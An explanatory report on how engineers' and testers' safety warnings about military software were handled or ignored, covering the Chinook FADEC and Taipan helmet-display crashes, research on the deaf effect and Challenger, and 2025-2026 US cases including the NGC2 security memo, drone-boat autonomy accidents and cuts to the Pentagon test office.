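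The critics' evidence also has limits. Not every anomaly found in a code review would affect an engine, and 74 of the serious ones were in the documentation. Engineers could not explain several of the 1994 incidents, so the incidents did not prove that software was to blame.

However, Boscombe Down's main claim was only that nobody could show that the software was safe. Neither Reid's figures nor the committee's conclusion addressed this claim, which would have been just as sound if ZD576 had landed normally in Inverness. Engineers improved the software after the crash, so at least part of the recommendation could be carried out.

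### What caused the crash, and who took the blame

Nobody has proved that FADEC caused the crash. The pilots had entered a left turn into the navigation computer to avoid the Mull, whose top was in cloud, but the helicopter did not turn. It carried no flight data or cockpit voice recorder. A yachtsman had seen it flying low and straight in good visibility. Everything still seemed normal about 18 seconds before impact. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, a civilian body that helped the RAF, found no evidence of a technical malfunction that could have caused the accident.

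Supporters of the pilots point to a fault code, E5, in the surviving engine computer's memory. The contractors called it a typical nuisance fault, but TechTarget connects the same code with severe damage to another Chinook in 1989. There are also signs that the pilots were asking for full power while the engines delivered only an intermediate amount. One pedal was at 77 per cent of its travel, when 5 to 10 per cent was normal, although the impact may have moved it.

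None of this explains why the helicopter did not turn. An engine fault might have distracted the pilots when they needed to turn or climb, but it would not have kept the helicopter on its heading. The pilots could also have misjudged their position without any fault.

Two air marshals who reviewed the inquiry found Tapper and the other pilot, Flight Lieutenant Rick Cook, grossly negligent. RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". Ministers defended the finding for years, largely because no malfunction had been found. Reid argued that if the surviving engine computer had been working, the other had been too. But the two operated largely independently, and the other was too badly damaged to check.

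The warning matters whatever caused the crash. A software error can disturb an engine and leave no physical trace, so the absence of damage does not rule one out. If the ministry's own experts could not say what FADEC would do, it was very difficult to have no doubt that FADEC had worked. The crash investigators did not know how many anomalies EDS-Scicon had found, and neither the RAF's inquiry report nor the Scottish fatal accident inquiry considered EDS-Scicon's review.

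Malcolm Rifkind, who had accepted the negligence finding as defence secretary, later changed his mind and said he had not received all the facts. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2002 that the finding was unjustified. In July 2011 a review by Lord Philip, a retired Scottish judge, recommended setting the finding aside. The government agreed and apologised to the pilots' families. The review cleared the pilots of gross negligence because the evidence did not meet the RAF's standard of proof, but it did not find that FADEC had caused the crash.

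Relatives of the passengers and crew have since argued that clearing the pilots left open why the ministry let anyone fly in the helicopter. Many of them joined the Chinook Justice Campaign, which in 2025 demanded a judge-led public inquiry and threatened to take the ministry to court for refusing one. It also wanted access to files that the government had closed until 2094. The ministry replied that the files contained personal information about other people and that a new inquiry was unlikely to find new evidence. Outsiders cannot easily judge that claim while the files are closed. But the best evidence of what the ministry knew is already public, because insiders' copies of the Boscombe Down papers reached the press.

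### A horizon inside the helmet

Australia's case involved a helmet display used in the MRH-90 Taipan, a European-designed transport helicopter flown by the Australian Army. The display, TopOwl, was made by the French company Thales and projects night vision and flight data together in front of the pilot's eyes. The flight data include the helicopter's attitude, meaning how far its nose points up or down and how far it leans to one side. A pilot over the sea on a dark night may be unable to see the horizon and has to rely on the display to judge attitude.

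Showing attitude is harder when the pilot looks sideways, or "off-axis". When the helicopter's nose drops, a pilot looking straight ahead sees the horizon move up, but a pilot looking 90 degrees to the right sees it tilt, as if the helicopter were banking. The same symbol can therefore match the outside view in one direction and contradict it in another, unless the software corrects for the pilot's head position or the pilot knows exactly what the symbol means.

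In 2019 the Army Aviation Test and Evaluation Section, the army's specialist test unit, assessed version 5.10 of the display software and found the off-axis symbols unacceptable. Lieutenant Colonel Brendan Reinhardt told the later inquiry that they created "unacceptable ambiguity", according to AAP's *Night vision helmets had unacceptable risk*. A pilot who looked away from the front at night or in difficult terrain might crash. The Nightly's *Taipan helicopter crash investigation ‘corrupted’, inquiry told* quotes a critic named Wilson, who said that the symbols moved in the opposite direction from usual when a pilot looked left or right, and that "you would become disoriented".

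This warning was more specific than Boscombe Down's because it identified the fault, the conditions in which it would matter and the accident it might cause. It came from people whose job was to find such faults, and they gave it before the army put version 5.10 into service.

### How the army approved version 5.10

The army had a second assessment, which it called an operational evaluation. Lieutenant Colonel Karl Hamlyn, a staff officer responsible for transport helicopters, relied on it in a decision brief advising Brigadier Fenwick, the director-general of army aviation, to recommend to the project office that version 5.10 enter service. According to the transcript of Hamlyn's evidence in the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *Inquiry into the Crash of a MRH-90 Taipan Helicopter* (2025), Hamlyn drafted the brief and Colonel Connolly, the director of capability management,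 cleared it. Fenwick marked it as seen on 20 March 2020.

The brief to Fenwick disclosed the objection. It described the history of testing, including the test section's report, and then stated that the operational evaluation had addressed the concerns.

How far that was true depends on what the evaluation tested. To address the test section's objection, the evaluators needed to put pilots in the conditions the specialists feared, looking to one side at night with little or no horizon, and measure whether they misread the helicopter's attitude. If the evaluation mainly tested whether experienced crews could complete ordinary missions, favourable results would be weak evidence, because a misleading symbol may do no harm on most flights. Pilots can also grow used to a display and still misread it when tired or surprised.

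Hamlyn was a helicopter pilot with more than 3,300 flying hours, but none were in the MRH-90, and he was not qualified on TopOwl. He therefore relied on others to tell him whether the evaluation had settled the matter, and Fenwick relied partly on Hamlyn's summary.

The software also had a target release date of 24 April 2020, so that instructors could get used to it before a special operations course in May. That was five weeks after Fenwick saw the brief. Hamlyn did not say that the deadline decided the matter, but it would have made another round of trials inconvenient.

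### The case for the display

Hamlyn said the German company that wrote the symbols had deliberately displayed attitude when a pilot looked off-axis, because someone landing in dust or poor visibility might be looking to the side and still need to know whether the nose was rising or falling. The company called this "an enhancing feature". Air Vice-Marshal Geoff Harland, who helped lead the inquiry, asked how incorrect attitude information could be an enhancement. Hamlyn answered that the company did not consider it incorrect in any way.

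HeliOps' *Deadly MRH90 Crash Report Part 2* says that the Australian Navy had also approved TopOwl and its software for its own purposes, and that the German Army used TopOwl. It also says there is no suggestion that TopOwl is defective. This is useful evidence that crews can fly safely with the display, but it does not answer the Australian test section's objection unless those crews flew in similar conditions, such as in formation at night, when a pilot often has to look to one side to watch another helicopter.

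Australia had also considered a different set of symbols, called MOD 4. Defence scientists helped write its specification, and Hamlyn said it would have included a distance-to-run display that the army particularly wanted. But only the German company, a subsidiary of Airbus, had the right to change the software. Airbus Australia had programmers, but its contract prohibited them from doing this work, and they had never done anything like it. Hamlyn expected MOD 4 to take many years and be very expensive, with no guaranteed delivery date, whereas version 5.10 already existed.

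These were good reasons to doubt that MOD 4 would arrive soon, but weaker ones for approving version 5.10, since the army could have kept the previous software or restricted flying in the conditions the test section had identified. Hamlyn also said that others had made the decisions about changing the off-axis symbols before he took over the job, after a handover in late 2016. If so, the army had judged a repair too expensive well before its testers called the symbols unacceptable, and it needed to reconsider the cost in light of their report.

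Senior officers knew that the helicopter was risky in other ways. Major General Stephen Jobson, a former head of Army Aviation Command, told the inquiry that the MRH-90 was "immature and under-performing" and that he had never been comfortable with its safety risk. He said the command had tried hard to eliminate or at least minimise the risk, according to The Nightly's *'Someone's gonna die'*. The inquiry also heard claims that army aviation was unhappy with the test section's findings.

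### The crash of Bushman 83

On the night of 28 July 2023, four Taipans were flying in formation near Lindeman Island, off Queensland, during a multinational exercise. One, callsign Bushman 83, descended rapidly and hit the sea. All four men aboard died: Danniel Lyon, Maxwell Nugent, Joseph Laycock and Alexander Naggs.

The Defence Flight Safety Bureau, which investigates military air accidents, reported in May 2025 that the pilots had become disoriented, according to AFP's *Australian chopper crash caused by pilot disorientation* (2025). The Australian Department of Defence's *Release aviation safety investigation report into Exercise Talisman Sabre 23 MRH-90 accident* (2025) states that such investigations do not try to assign blame. HeliOps criticised the bureau for apparently deciding not to examine how the army had accepted TopOwl or what risk the display posed that night.

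A separate inquiry by the inspector-general did examine this. Former judge Margaret McMurdo led it with Harland, and it held 57 days of public hearings between February 2024 and May 2025, according to IGADF. Its final report became public in November 2026. The Queenslander's *String of tragic flaws led to fatal helicopter crash* (2026) reported that the inquiry named spatial disorientation as the primary cause, made worse by limited visibility, fatigue and known equipment deficiencies.

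The inquiry therefore named equipment deficiencies as a contributing factor in the accident, which the British inquiries never did with FADEC. But this finding does not establish that the pilots looked sideways and followed a misleading symbol, or that they would have survived with the older software. A pilot can become disoriented at night even with a good display, and tiredness makes it more likely.

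The report found that the army's testers had judged the helmet displays a safety risk and that nobody had investigated this further. The concern went no higher partly because of tension between the testers and parts of army aviation's chain of command. The finding that nobody investigated further is hard to reconcile with Hamlyn's evidence that an operational evaluation had addressed the concern. Perhaps the inquiry did not think the evaluation had really investigated the problem, or perhaps it meant that the disagreement never reached anyone outside army aviation. Either way, Fenwick's brief described the issue as settled, but the inquiry considered it unresolved.

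People had warned about more than the display. Lyon, who died in the crash, had said that administrative work was taking up pilots' flying time and could lead to a death. Army aviation had known about high rates of fatigue since 2016, and fatigue was at a four-year high when the helicopter crashed. McMurdo found that the army had put delivery ahead of safety and had got used to an elevated risk. Nobody had completed a risk assessment before the exercise.

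In early December 2026, Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of the defence force, accepted almost all of the recommendations, according to Australian Aviation's *Defence chief accepts recommendations from Taipan enquiry* (2026). Australia had already retired the Taipan, so any benefit will go to the crews of other aircraft.

### What the objections could block

Boscombe Down could refuse to recommend a release but could not prevent one. Its test squadron could ground only the helicopters it flew itself, and did so on 1 June 1994. This protected the test crews, who understood the danger best, but the RAF's own crews kept flying. To stop those flights, the squadron had to ask its superiors and the project manager to pass on a recommendation, which the RAF could reject.

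The Australian test section's objection did not block release either. It went to a brigadier together with a more favourable assessment, and nobody had to get the test section to agree that its concerns had been met. An organisation that can obtain a second opinion and then choose which one to believe has little reason to fear an objection from its testers. The British ministry had no comparable second review of the FADEC code to cite, so it was more openly overruling its own experts when it went ahead.

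Because the Australian brief described the hazard as "addressed" by an evaluation, Fenwick also did not need to accept the risk formally. He could approve version 5.10 without saying that he was willing to let crews fly with a display his own specialists had called unacceptable.

Neither crash investigation fully considered the objections, either. The British investigators did not have the full findings on FADEC, and the Australian safety bureau did little to examine the approval of the display. McMurdo's inquiry found that the bureau was subject to the chain of command and could not act independently. Britain set up a more independent regulator for military aviation in 2010, 16 years after the Mull of Kintyre crash.

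## What research says about why warnings are withheld or disbelieved

The British and Australian testers put their objections in writing, but the helicopters still flew. In other cases, engineers never pass on their warnings. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly outside the armed forces. Some study why people keep bad news to themselves, and others study why managers who hear it carry on regardless. Two older bodies of research, on the space shuttle Challenger and on Pearl Harbor, focus less on timid engineers or stubborn managers than on how people in an organisation see a warning when they have lived with the same fault for years or receive many warnings.

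### Keeping bad news from the boss

Mark Keil, who studies failing software projects at Georgia State University, has run experiments with colleagues on whether people report problems at work. Participants read a story in which they discover a problem, then rate on a seven-point scale how willing they are to report it. The story varies slightly between participants, so the researchers can measure how much each detail matters. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied the damage that a failed project would do. In *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, Keil, Smith and colleagues examined the climate of the organisation, among other things.

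The most detailed results come from Keil's doctoral student Chongwoo Park. For the first of three experiments in Park (2007), *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, 155 undergraduates imagined finding a serious bug a week before their company installed new software. In one version the software controlled radiation treatment for cancer and the bug could kill patients. In the other it managed clients' money and could bankrupt them. The boss disliked such news and had fired people for reporting it. Average willingness to report was as follows:

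| Harm from the bug | 99 per cent of users affected | One in a billion affected |
|---|---|---|
| Patients die | 6.26 | 5.14 |
| Clients go bankrupt | 5.89 | 4.71 |

The number of people at risk had a large effect on participants' willingness to report, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, while the kind of harm had a much smaller effect. Participants who rated themselves as more moral were somewhat more willing to report, but talkative people were not significantly more willing than quiet ones.

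In the second experiment, 159 students found major defects either in their own part of the software or in a supplier's. They were more willing to speak up when they could show that the fault was not theirs. A deadline one month away, instead of twelve, made them more likely to think the boss ought to know, but Park found no direct effect on their willingness to tell the boss. If this carries over to weapons, programme office staff will find it easier to report a fault than the developer's engineers who wrote the code, although the engineers will usually notice the fault first.

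The third experiment, with 250 students, compared three possible causes of a "climate of silence", the belief that speaking up is dangerous or not worth the effort. Park measured how strongly each was related to the climate using a standardised coefficient, where 0 means no relationship and larger numbers mean a stronger one. The coefficient was 0.48 for the manager's usual reaction to bad news, 0.18 for differences in age, sex and ethnicity between staff and top managers, and 0.14 for centralised decisions with no formal reporting channel. The climate strongly reduced willingness to report (−0.56).

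The reporting system in Park's story led to the same project manager whose reaction the participants had just read about. The experiment therefore shows that giving people a new way to report to a hostile manager does little good. It did not test a system that bypasses the manager, which an engineer in a defence company may need, so it leaves open whether companies should change how managers respond to bad news before building another reporting system.

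### The deaf effect

Keil and Dan Robey coined the term "deaf effect" after interviewing auditors whose reports of trouble on software projects had gone unheeded. In later experiments, participants instead received the warning and had to decide what to do.

In Cuellar's *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (2007), 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just heard of serious problems with a system and could either put it into use or hold it for more testing. Cuellar varied whether the person reporting the problems was credible and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant the warning seemed, and participants who thought it relevant were more willing to hold the system. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006) describes an earlier experiment in which the messenger's gender also affected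 how relevant the warning seemed.

How managers respond to a warning also depends on their relationship with the messenger. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, found that people took a warning more seriously, and saw more risk in the project, when they regarded the messenger as a partner. The relationship had a stronger effect when they felt firmly in control of the project.

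*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* tested whether support from top management could make up for a bad relationship between an internal auditor and a project owner. Accounting students in Belgium, 78 of whom gave usable answers, played the person in charge of a pensions system that would earn an insurance company €60 million if it reached the market first and worked reliably. An internal auditor, Mr Johnson, reported serious weaknesses in the testing and advised against continuing as planned. Some students read that he was a trusted partner, and others that he had a history of embarrassing project owners and was "an opponent who is not to be trusted". Some also read that the executive board followed up his recommendations in person.

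Students who saw the auditor as a partner were much less likely to continue the project (a coefficient of −0.41). The board's support made no difference on average. It helped when the auditor was an opponent and may have backfired when he was a partner, though the latter result needs repeating because each group had only about 20 students. In a similar experiment, reported in *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, the auditor added that most other project owners stopped in such circumstances. This helped if he was a partner but had no detectable effect if he was an opponent.

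The strength of these experiments is that Mr Johnson's findings were the same in every version, so differences in how participants responded cannot come from the quality of his evidence. But it was reasonable for participants to ignore a man described as untrustworthy, and nobody can say whether stopping the imaginary project was the right decision.

The remedy would be for testers to work with a programme's staff early and earn their trust, and to call on senior support if the relationship is poor. But a tester whom everyone regards as a partner may find it harder to deliver a bad report, and the Pentagon's test office was already too favourable to the services' weapons when GAO audited it in 1988.

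### From classrooms to weapons programmes

None of these participants was deciding about a real weapon. They said what they would do in a story, where honesty carried no risk, and most were in their early twenties with a few years' work experience or less. Park acknowledges that they might behave differently in reality. Their high scores for willingness to report therefore probably overstate how willing people would be if reporting could damage their careers.

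Age and inexperience may matter less than they seem. According to *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms*, Nuijten and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested their basic model on students and on practitioners. The defence setting is a bigger problem. An engineer's warning about a weapon may have to pass through a company, a programme office and a military command, partly in secret, and officers cannot easily resign or ignore rank. Delay also affects troops waiting for the equipment, not just profits.

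The military cases support parts of the research. The Taipan inquiry found that tension between the testers and their chain of command helped stop the concern about helmet displays from going higher, which fits the research on partners and opponents. Boscombe Down's engineers had both expertise and an official duty to report, but the RAF still flew the Chinook. Credibility and a formal role may make a warning more persuasive, but they do not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The experiments are a safer guide to the direction of effects in military settings than to their size.

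### Challenger and the fault that kept coming back

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape through a joint. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned hours before the launch that the seals might be unsafe in the cold (Hond, 2025, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

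In a telephone conference the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest flight so far. The forecast was far colder. NASA officials challenged the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to confer among themselves, and withdrew the company's objection.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident and much of the press blamed managers who had knowingly overridden the engineers under schedule and budget pressure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent about ten years on the records, argued instead that the launch was a mistake that had begun years earlier, not calculated wrongdoing. Shuttles had been coming back with damaged seals. Each time, engineers found the cause and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant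 putty. Because the shuttles kept returning, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Secrecy and the division of knowledge between separate groups made it worse.

The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had a one in 20 chance of disaster, there would be a 29 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.95^24). Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in the Gulf War, but that was similarly weak evidence against Hawley's warning about automatic mode.

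Vaughan's account explains why NASA kept flying with damaged seals better than it explains the evening before the launch. By then the engineers no longer treated the problem as normal, and had said plainly that the next morning would be outside their experience. Hond reports that they did not have enough data to persuade NASA. Yet the commission later compared all the earlier flights for which it had data. It found heat damage to the seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. The data existed before the decision, but nobody had compared the flights this way.

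Schedule pressure is also compatible with Vaughan's theory, since managers who badly want to launch will more easily accept a reassuring explanation. Another rival theory is groupthink, in which members of a close group put harmony first and stop questioning one another. According to *Astronomy*, social scientists pointed to NASA's overconfidence and to the engineers' position as outsiders from a contractor. That position resembles the "opponent" role in the later experiments.

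Normalisation is easiest to recognise after an accident. Every complex machine has faults that its operators have learned to live with, and many are harmless, so a manager cannot use Vaughan's theory to work out which tolerated fault to worry about. The theory does suggest writing down in advance how much damage, or what conditions, would stop the next flight, and demanding new evidence from anyone who wants to move the limit. Under such a rule, NASA would have had to show that a cold launch was safe, instead of asking the engineers to prove that it was dangerous.

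### Signals, noise and the price of stopping

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND research organisation, found a less personal explanation when she studied the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. American officials had intercepted messages and seen other signs of danger. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she used "signals" for the clues that pointed to the attack and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. It became clear which clues mattered only after the attack, because beforehand they were also consistent with several other Japanese plans.

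In the book's foreword, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often fail to act until they are sure the moment has come, "which is usually too late". He also counted dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling among the causes of surprise. Patriot's track classification fault was one such danger, because the system's developers and testers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes.

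Suppose a programme office receives 100 warnings a year, all equally urgent in tone, and two of them precede a disaster. A manager who ignores every warning will be right 98 times and will still have two disasters. If each halt costs $2 million and each disaster $60 million, halting for every warning would cost $200 million to prevent $120 million of damage. Halting every time saves money only if a disaster costs more than 50 times as much as a halt. In war, soldiers may also die because a halt leaves them without the equipment.

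Now suppose a quick check costs $100,000 per warning and flags both serious warnings and ten of the other 98. Checking all 100 costs $10 million, and halting for the 12 flagged warnings costs another $24 million. The office prevents both disasters for $34 million, and one in six of its halts is necessary instead of one in 50. If the check missed one of the serious warnings, it would still pay for itself, but one disaster would happen despite a warning.

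The check works because a positive result is almost ten times as common among the serious warnings as among the rest. An urgent tone is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Better questions are whether anyone can reproduce the fault, how close it is to causing a failure, and whether the dangerous conditions are likely to occur soon. The Army could have answered all three about Patriot's clock error with the Israeli data and a few calls about running times. A second source also helps, but only if it is independent, because two engineers who have read the same test report provide little more evidence than one.

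Even good checks leave some doubt, and waiting for more information takes time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as an analyst's choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. Wohlstetter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence*, recommended arranging in advance actions that are "right and feasible in response to ambiguous signals", including signals that might be false. For a weapon, that could mean a temporary limit on its use or a second check before firing. Restarting a Patriot took no more than 90 seconds, so even a fairly doubtful warning about its clock would have justified a restart.

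Her argument also implies that encouraging people to speak up can make serious warnings harder to find. Suppose managers become more welcoming and the office receives 300 warnings a year instead of 100, of which three precede a disaster instead of two. The extra serious warning gives the office a chance to prevent a disaster it would not otherwise have heard about. But only one warning in 100 is now serious, down from one in 50, and unless the office has more people to check them, the extra one may go unread.

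## New command software, drone boats and cuts to independent testing, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025 the American armed forces have issued more software as prototypes, which engineers change every few weeks while soldiers try them out. Engineers can fix faults much faster than in the earlier cases, but a warning can be out of date before anyone outside the programme reads it. Over the same period, the Pentagon cut most of the staff of its independent test office, leaving fewer people to check whether a warning still held.

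### A memo about the Army's command software

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army system that lets soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders share data in real time. In 2025 the Army awarded Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Microsoft, the data company Palantir and several smaller firms. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

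On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a technology chief in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote an internal memo about the prototype's security. Chiulli was its authorizing official, the person who judges whether the Army can accept a system's security risk. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

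Any authorised user of the system could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance or job. The system also kept no log of what users did, so investigators could not have traced a leak to the person responsible. It ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

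Many of those vulnerabilities may have been harmless, but the weaknesses made one another worse. An intruder who got in through one flawed application or stolen account might have reached everything else without leaving a trace. Chiulli treated the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access. The memo also criticised the Army's "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

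The news site Breaking Defense made the memo public on 1 October. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army's streamlined security process had helped the programme office and the developer put mitigations in place. Particle News' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary of the press coverage, adds that Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work.

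Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Palantir's statement could be true and still not address the memo, which counted vulnerabilities in other companies' applications and described access and logging problems in the system as a whole. Anduril's statement could also be true, but a developer that changes its software every few weeks can say the same about almost any written assessment. A list of the findings showing which version corrected each one and who had retested it would have been more convincing, but none has become public.

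### Did the NGC2 warning work?

By the summer of 2026 the Army had many more checks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that NGC2 then combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who leads the Army's work on command systems, said each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it. The Army excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements, and Army Cyber Command assessed the system's defences during trials. In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked into the problem.

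In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division also used NGC2 under simulated attack, in a large exercise in Colorado that included cyber attacks and electronic jamming, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In June 2026, after ten months of trials with two divisions, the Army announced that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery and chose Anduril to lead work on the system's shared data software.

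Chiulli's warning therefore seems to have worked better than most of those in the earlier cases. The Army acted on it within weeks, and the later checks on applications filled the gap described in the memo. It helped that Chiulli had formal authority over security, that soldiers were using the prototype in exercises and not in combat, and that engineers could change the software quickly. But nearly all the evidence of improvement comes from officials responsible for NGC2. They have not said publicly whether users can now see only the data they are cleared to see.

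Publicity probably did not cause most of the repairs. If Garciga's account is right, engineers had already made many of them when the story broke, less than four weeks after the memo. The coverage did make the Army and the companies respond publicly, and it revealed that one application still had problems. Palantir's shares fell more than 7 per cent on the Friday after the story appeared, and knowing that a memo can hurt a company in this way may lead officials to soften future warnings.

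The system will face a larger test as more units receive it. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans*. GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the system's lifetime cost. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but said the Army had already dealt with these gaps. Welch acknowledged that later units might have less time to prepare than the two test divisions. They may also have fewer of the developers' engineers nearby when something goes wrong.

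### Drone boats off California

The Navy's drone boats ran an early version of such software in open water. They were part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme begun in 2023 to acquire thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. BlackSea Technologies built many of the boats, and Anduril and L3Harris supplied competing software to run them without a crew.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. The idling was meant as a fail-safe, but it left the boats in the path of other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning towing them ashore.

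Four sailors then put a warning in a routine follow-up report. They described "continuous operational security violations, safety violations" and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They said there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration at once. The Wall Street Journal saw the report and published its account on 27 November 2025. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes that account. The Navy answered that the exercise had been handled safely. The published accounts do not show whether anyone changed the configuration or replied to the sailors.

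The next month a boat running L3Harris's software nearly killed a towboat captain. Katrina Manson describes the accident in her book *Project Maven*, extracted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing the drones out of a harbour, with the drones' autonomy switched off, when one drone's autonomy came on. The software required the drone to stay at least 80 metres from every other object, which it could not do while tied to a towboat. The drone sped back and forth until the towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water, and then the drone turned towards him. Another captain steered his own boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out.

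A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. In the Patriot accident of 2003, an order to ready the launchers released a missile. In both cases, a small human action had a far larger effect because of the mode the machine was in or could enter. After the drone accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. These sensible changes suggest that the design had made the operator's mistake too easy. Competing companies also agreed to share safety lessons.

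In July, during another test off California, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported in August that the boats came from BlackSea and its rival Saronic. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the collision and the capsizing both involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris.

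The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon called its testing "competitive and iterative", and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The sailors' report in May warned about Anduril, not L3Harris's software, so the capsizing did not confirm their warning. But the report and the capsizing both happened under the same deadline. Replicator eventually delivered hundreds of drones, not thousands.

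Anduril defended its record in a blog post, writing "We do fail … a lot," according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Shannon Prior, a spokesperson, told Reuters that the reported incidents were isolated examples across hundreds of tests and that failures were a natural and intentional part of testing. Hart, who co-wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, similarly argued in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield.

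They are right that a programme with no test failures is probably not testing hard enough. But this does not answer the sailors, who complained about safety violations and misleading guidance from the company as well as boats that stopped. People in a risky trial need accurate information about the risk, even if everyone expects some equipment to fail.

### The test office loses most of its staff

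On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The memo estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office's senior civilian leaders went on leave immediately, and contractors had seven days to stop supplying staff.

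Accounts of the office's previous size differ. A defence official gave a total of 94 people, 82 of them civilians, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's figure of 126 authorised civilian posts, with people in 106 of them. GAO also published a breakdown of authorised civilian posts:

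| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The total for May is 89, not 126, perhaps because the table omits two directorates that the office abolished. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one covered networks, space and missile defence, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The office rebuilt its cyber and space staff fastest. In January 2026, its land-warfare group still had only five of its earlier 19 posts.

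The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the staff cut does not explain the whole drop. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose, from about two to nearly four.

The remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that managed it had to stop work. The deputy directors' posts lost the senior rank that had put them on a more equal footing with the generals and admirals who ran weapons programmes.

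Some critics objected before any of this had happened. Senator Jack Reed called the cut "reckless and damaging". William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon procurement, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that faults got fixed because the press and Congress read the test office's annual report. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited press reports that the cut was retaliation for the test office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield. Hegseth's memo gives efficiency as the only reason, and the Pentagon has not published the review behind it.

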